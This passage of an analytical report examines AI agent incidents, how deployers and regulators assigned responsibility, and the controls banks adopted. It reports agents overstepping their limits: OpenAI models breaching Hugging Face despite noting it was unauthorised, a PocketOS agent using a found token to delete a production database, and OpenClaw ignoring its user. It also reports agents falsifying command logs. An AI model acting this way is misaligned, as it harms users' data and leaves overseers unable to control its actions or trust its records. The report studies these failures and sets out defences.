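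The formula also helps interpret the other experiments. Zhang and colleagues left the forbidden actions available, so *b* was close to 1 and their 19.2% roughly estimates *a* for those tasks. Ying and colleagues lowered *a* from 62% to zero by restoring the limits, while the forbidden action stayed available. Zero violations can also mean very little. Xu and Wu (2026) found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, but in Bouke's reading the software blocked the prohibited tools, so *b* was zero and *e* would have been zero for any model.

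*a* and *b* are not fully independent. An agent may make more attempts if it sees an easy opening, or fewer after an error message. A low *b* can also mean that the agent lacked skill, and a more skilful model might get through the same barrier. In the two worked examples, *a* and *b* describe whole runs, so if an agent tried several times in one run, each attempt had a lower chance of success than the calculated *b*.

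An agent that keeps trying can get past a barrier that blocks most attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an agent that tries five times has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of succeeding at least once. A deployer could limit this by having the software end the run, or at least alert somebody, after the first blocked attempt.

Incident reports can't supply *a* or *b*, because people generally write them after an attempt has succeeded. Twenty of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit had an effect outside scope, but this doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeed, because blocked attempts are rarely counted as incidents. The ratio of 47 from OpenAI's hacking test doesn't help either, since it compares types of task and doesn't include the number of attempts the agents made.

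Experiments could supply both numbers, but few do. Bouke also examined 102 evaluations of agents. Only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones to any extent, and only 11 of those included the distinction in their scoring. Most of the 102 also did not separate running out of time or attempts from other kinds of failure, and the evaluations used 17 units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. Their percentages are therefore hard to compare.

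Deployers are better placed than outside researchers to measure how often agents overstep. The software that runs an agent's tool requests can log the number of runs, the number of requests it blocked and the number of forbidden requests later found to have gone through. The last number will always be too low, because some violations go unnoticed. Even so, a company that published all three every month would give a better estimate for its own agents than any of the incident collections can.

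## Who was held responsible and what deployers changed

After an incident, the deployer usually names a cause within days and changes something soon afterwards, but it sometimes revises its first explanation. Microsoft, for example, first blamed users for Tay's behavior, then blamed its own oversight the next day.

| Case | Whom or what the first statement blamed | Did the deployer withdraw the system? | Limit added | Compensation | Outside investigation |
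|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | "A coordinated effort" by users | Yes, within 24 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bing, 2023 | Long sessions that could confuse the model | No | Five turns per session, later raised | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tessa, 2023 | The woman who reported it, whose post a NEDA official called a lie | Yes, within a day of receiving screenshots | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
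| Air Canada, 2022 to 2024 | The chatbot's "misleading words" | Unknown | Unknown | 812.02 Canadian dollars, by order | A tribunal, on written evidence |
| MyCity, 2024 | Nobody; the mayor admitted some wrong answers | Only in early 2026 | A more prominent disclaimer | Unknown | Journalists and the City Comptroller |
| Replit, 2025 | Replit itself | No | Separate development and production databases | Refund promised, payment unknown | Unknown |
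| Kiro, 2025 | "User error" and misconfigured access | Unknown | Peer review for production access | Unknown | Unknown |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Its founder blamed Cursor and Railway | Unknown | 48-hour delay on deletions through Railway's API | Data restored, payment unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Yes, the research model | Fewer outgoing connections, no shared package service | Unknown | Researchers from METR and Redwood |
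| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | Instructions that "did not rule out form submissions" | Yes, Anthropic ended the test | A validation step for future tests | Unknown | Unknown |

The 812.02 dollars Air Canada was ordered to pay is the only confirmed award among the ten cases, and the ruling came 15 months after the chatbot's answer. The outside investigations were also limited. The tribunal based its decision on what the two sides submitted, which included almost nothing about the chatbot. The researchers at OpenAI saw far more, but OpenAI chose which week they examined.

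### What each response repairs

Some deployers denied responsibility. Air Canada said it was not responsible for its chatbot's information, and the German company Aesthetify told a court that its chatbot worked autonomously, but both lost their cases. Denying responsibility fixes none of the three kinds of failure and can delay a fix. NEDA's communications vice-president first called the report of Tessa's diet advice a lie, and only then asked for screenshots.

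Blaming the configuration or the user can be more useful because the diagnosis may be right, although blaming Tay's users did not fix anything by itself. Amazon said that an engineer's role had overly broad permissions, which means a boundary was not enforced by its account, and it then required peer review.

Taking a system offline stops the harm whichever limit failed, but it does not fix the problem. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later, and it misbehaved again. Companies are also more willing to withdraw a chatbot than a product that customers pay for and build on. Replit, for example, kept its agent running while it separated the development and production databases.

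Like a denial, New York's disclaimer left the chatbot as it was.

New technical limits are the main remedy when a boundary exists but isn't enforced. They can also set a boundary where none existed, as Microsoft's cap on Bing's conversations did. Railway's 48-hour delay leaves more time to detect and undo a violation, though it doesn't prevent one.

Publishing an account of an incident mostly helps uncover others that went undetected, including at other companies. Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three breaches. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company during a test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Meta may have had its own reasons for disclosing this, but Anthropic's search is good evidence that one company's disclosure can lead another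 to find its own incidents. A full report also gives other developers the details they need to look for the same weakness. Amazon has not published a full report on the Kiro outage.

### California bars one defence

In California, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added this rule as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

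The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can present evidence about causation and foreseeability or show that somebody else shared the fault. For example, a company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, even though it can't argue that the agent acted alone.

That leaves part of the original problem unsolved. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, which may make it hard for courts to apply tests based on foreseeability and blame. The final law still leaves foreseeability for the court to decide. But each published incident makes it harder for deployers to argue that they were surprised. In early 2025, a deployer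 might honestly have said that it never expected a coding agent to delete a live database. After the incidents involving Replit, Kiro and PocketOS, a court would have good reason to doubt that claim.

### The FTC's inquiry and its chairman's hammerless tool

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, as Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In mid-October, CBS News published *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

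Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) describes the FTC's demands, which ran to more than 50 pages for each company and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The inquiry also includes METR, whose staff had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no enforcement action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

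FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. At an event in Austin on 25 September, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said audit trails had shown that supposedly uncontrollable systems were following their instructions. He wants to use existing law, and suggested that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

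Ferguson also compared agents to a hammer, but agents, unlike hammers, can depart from their instructions. Some of OpenAI's agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their authorisation before they went ahead, and the PocketOS agent deleted a volume without being told to.

Ferguson's conclusion can hold without his claim about the audit trails. A company chooses the model, the tools and the credentials, so it can be responsible even for an agent that disobeys. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) makes a similar point about PocketOS, where the agent broke written rules but used access that people had made available.

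Ferguson's record suggests he would not blame developers for everything their models do. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, objecting to punishing a provider merely for what others might do with its product. On the same day he backed a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. Brinsa also stresses that Ferguson's Austin remarks are not law.

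### Why hacking laws fit badly

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer. One difficulty is that the main federal anti-hacking law applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally, as the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

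Requiring proof of intent also rewards poor monitoring, since a company that never checks what its agents do can more easily say it didn't know. A negligence claim avoids this problem because failing to check may itself be careless.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes two attempts to hold companies legally responsible. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October that could expose the builders and business users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking. It was still a proposal in November. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the claim.

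### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation without proving intent or negligence. They must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive expressly counts software as a product.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so they do not apply retroactively to the incidents in the table. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old directive covered products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December".

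It would also have excluded several of them because of the kind of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The directive would not cover Jake Moffatt, who lost money on air tickets but suffered none of these kinds of damage, or PocketOS, which is a company. The family photographs that Claude Cowork reportedly removed are closer to what it covers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who recovered them through Dropbox. A professor in Europe who lost such notes for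 good could not claim for them, because the directive does not cover work files.

For losses it does cover, the directive helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A defendant that said as little about its software as Air Canada did would therefore be taking a serious risk.

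Developers can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may matter for programs such as OpenClaw.

### Four companies and one deleted database

Anthropic supplied the model that deleted PocketOS's database, Cursor supplied the coding tool, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS created the token. All four contributed to the loss, and each could reasonably blame the others. Anthropic and Cursor had made no public statement by the time Railway restored the data, so the arguments given for them below are ones they could make.

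Anthropic's model produced the request to delete the volume. Differences between models in the experiments suggest that training could make a model less likely to use a credential it finds in an unrelated file. That improvement would reach every customer. Anthropic bears some responsibility when its model searches for other people's credentials, even though it doesn't know what tokens customers have left in their files or what those tokens unlock, and no training makes a model follow every rule. Those limits are a good reason to put barriers around the model as well.

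Cursor's software ran the agent's commands, and Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive ones. A company that advertises a safeguard should explain clearly which commands get past it, even if, as Cursor could argue, no filter recognises every dangerous request to every outside service and users can approve commands in advance.

Railway made the loss much worse by deleting the volume immediately, along with the backups. In its defence, it carried out a request that had a valid token, and it had documented where the backups were. But it added a delay to deletions within about a week, which suggests it could have protected customers earlier without making the API useless.

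PocketOS chose the agent, left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup of its own. Its founder's best reply is that Railway never warned him how much the token could do. That matters in dividing the blame between PocketOS and Railway, but it matters less to a car rental company whose bookings were missing, because it bought its service from PocketOS.

These arguments confuse who should repair the weakness with who should pay first. Railway was best placed to repair it, because one change protected all its customers from the same mistake. The rental companies had the strongest reason to seek payment from PocketOS, which could then try to recover money from its suppliers. Dickinson Wright and Brinsa describe chains of responsibility that leave out the infrastructure provider.

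If a rental company sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not argue in its defence that the agent had caused the harm autonomously, but it could present evidence that Anthropic, Cursor and Railway shared the fault. If the rental company sued Railway instead, section 1714.46 would probably not restrict Railway's defence, because Railway had not developed, modified or used the agent.

Contracts can undo much of this sharing. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If courts enforce such a term, a small company could have to compensate its own customers without recovering anything from the provider. The EU directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person. It also lets that person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. But neither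 protection would help PocketOS recover its own business losses.

### Banks that had not had an incident

Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened control of their internal agents after the Hugging Face attack, although no bank had suffered such an incident. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) bases this mainly on unnamed banking and industry sources, and attributes some measures to a single source. It doesn't name the banks that made particular changes, so it is unclear how common each measure is.

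The banks are giving agents fewer credentials, separating them from critical systems, and keeping test environments apart from the systems used for daily business. These changes address the kind of access that made the PocketOS deletion possible. Some banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, as Kiro reportedly did when it inherited an engineer's access.

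Banks are also limiting how long an agent can run and how much work it can do. A time limit makes sense after OpenAI's experience, because agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. But it doesn't stop a fast mistake like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Another measure is to keep passwords and activity records where agents can't change them. The records should show which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their command logs, which shows why agents shouldn't control these records.

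The banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it has started. Summer Yue needed something like this when OpenClaw ignored her messages. At a bank, though, switching off an agent can interrupt loan processing or fraud detection, so banks are testing backup procedures for that work. Without them, staff might hesitate to use the switch.

One source told Reuters that the attack had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the newest models. Slower adoption is a real loss if the agents would have done useful work safely. But banks can speed up adoption again once they trust their controls, while they may not be able to undo a leak of customer records.

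### Do the measures reduce incidents?

The Reuters report gives no figures for incidents before and after the banks' changes. Since none of the banks had suffered a comparable incident, a continued absence of incidents would be little evidence that the new controls work. If the true rate were one incident per 1,000 runs, a bank's agents would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 runs without one. The bank also has to assume that it would have noticed every incident.

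Ying and colleagues' experiment in a simulated workplace most strongly supports removing credentials and tools an agent doesn't need, and supports restoring lost instructions somewhat less. The main evidence for product safeguards is OpenAI's preliminary test of its own models.

These results do not show how many real incidents a bank's controls will prevent. The Ying experiment tested prohibited actions that the researchers had defined in advance, but a bank may overlook a route to its critical systems. The experiment also did not test disclaimers, peer review or a 48-hour delay. A delay and a separate backup can reduce the damage from mistaken deletions even if they remain as frequent, as Baude's recovered lecture notes illustrate.

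A bank could test its controls without waiting for an incident. It could leave a fake credential in a file unrelated to an agent's task and count how often the agent tries to use it, before and after the new limits take effect. The credential would unlock nothing, but each attempt would trigger an alarm.
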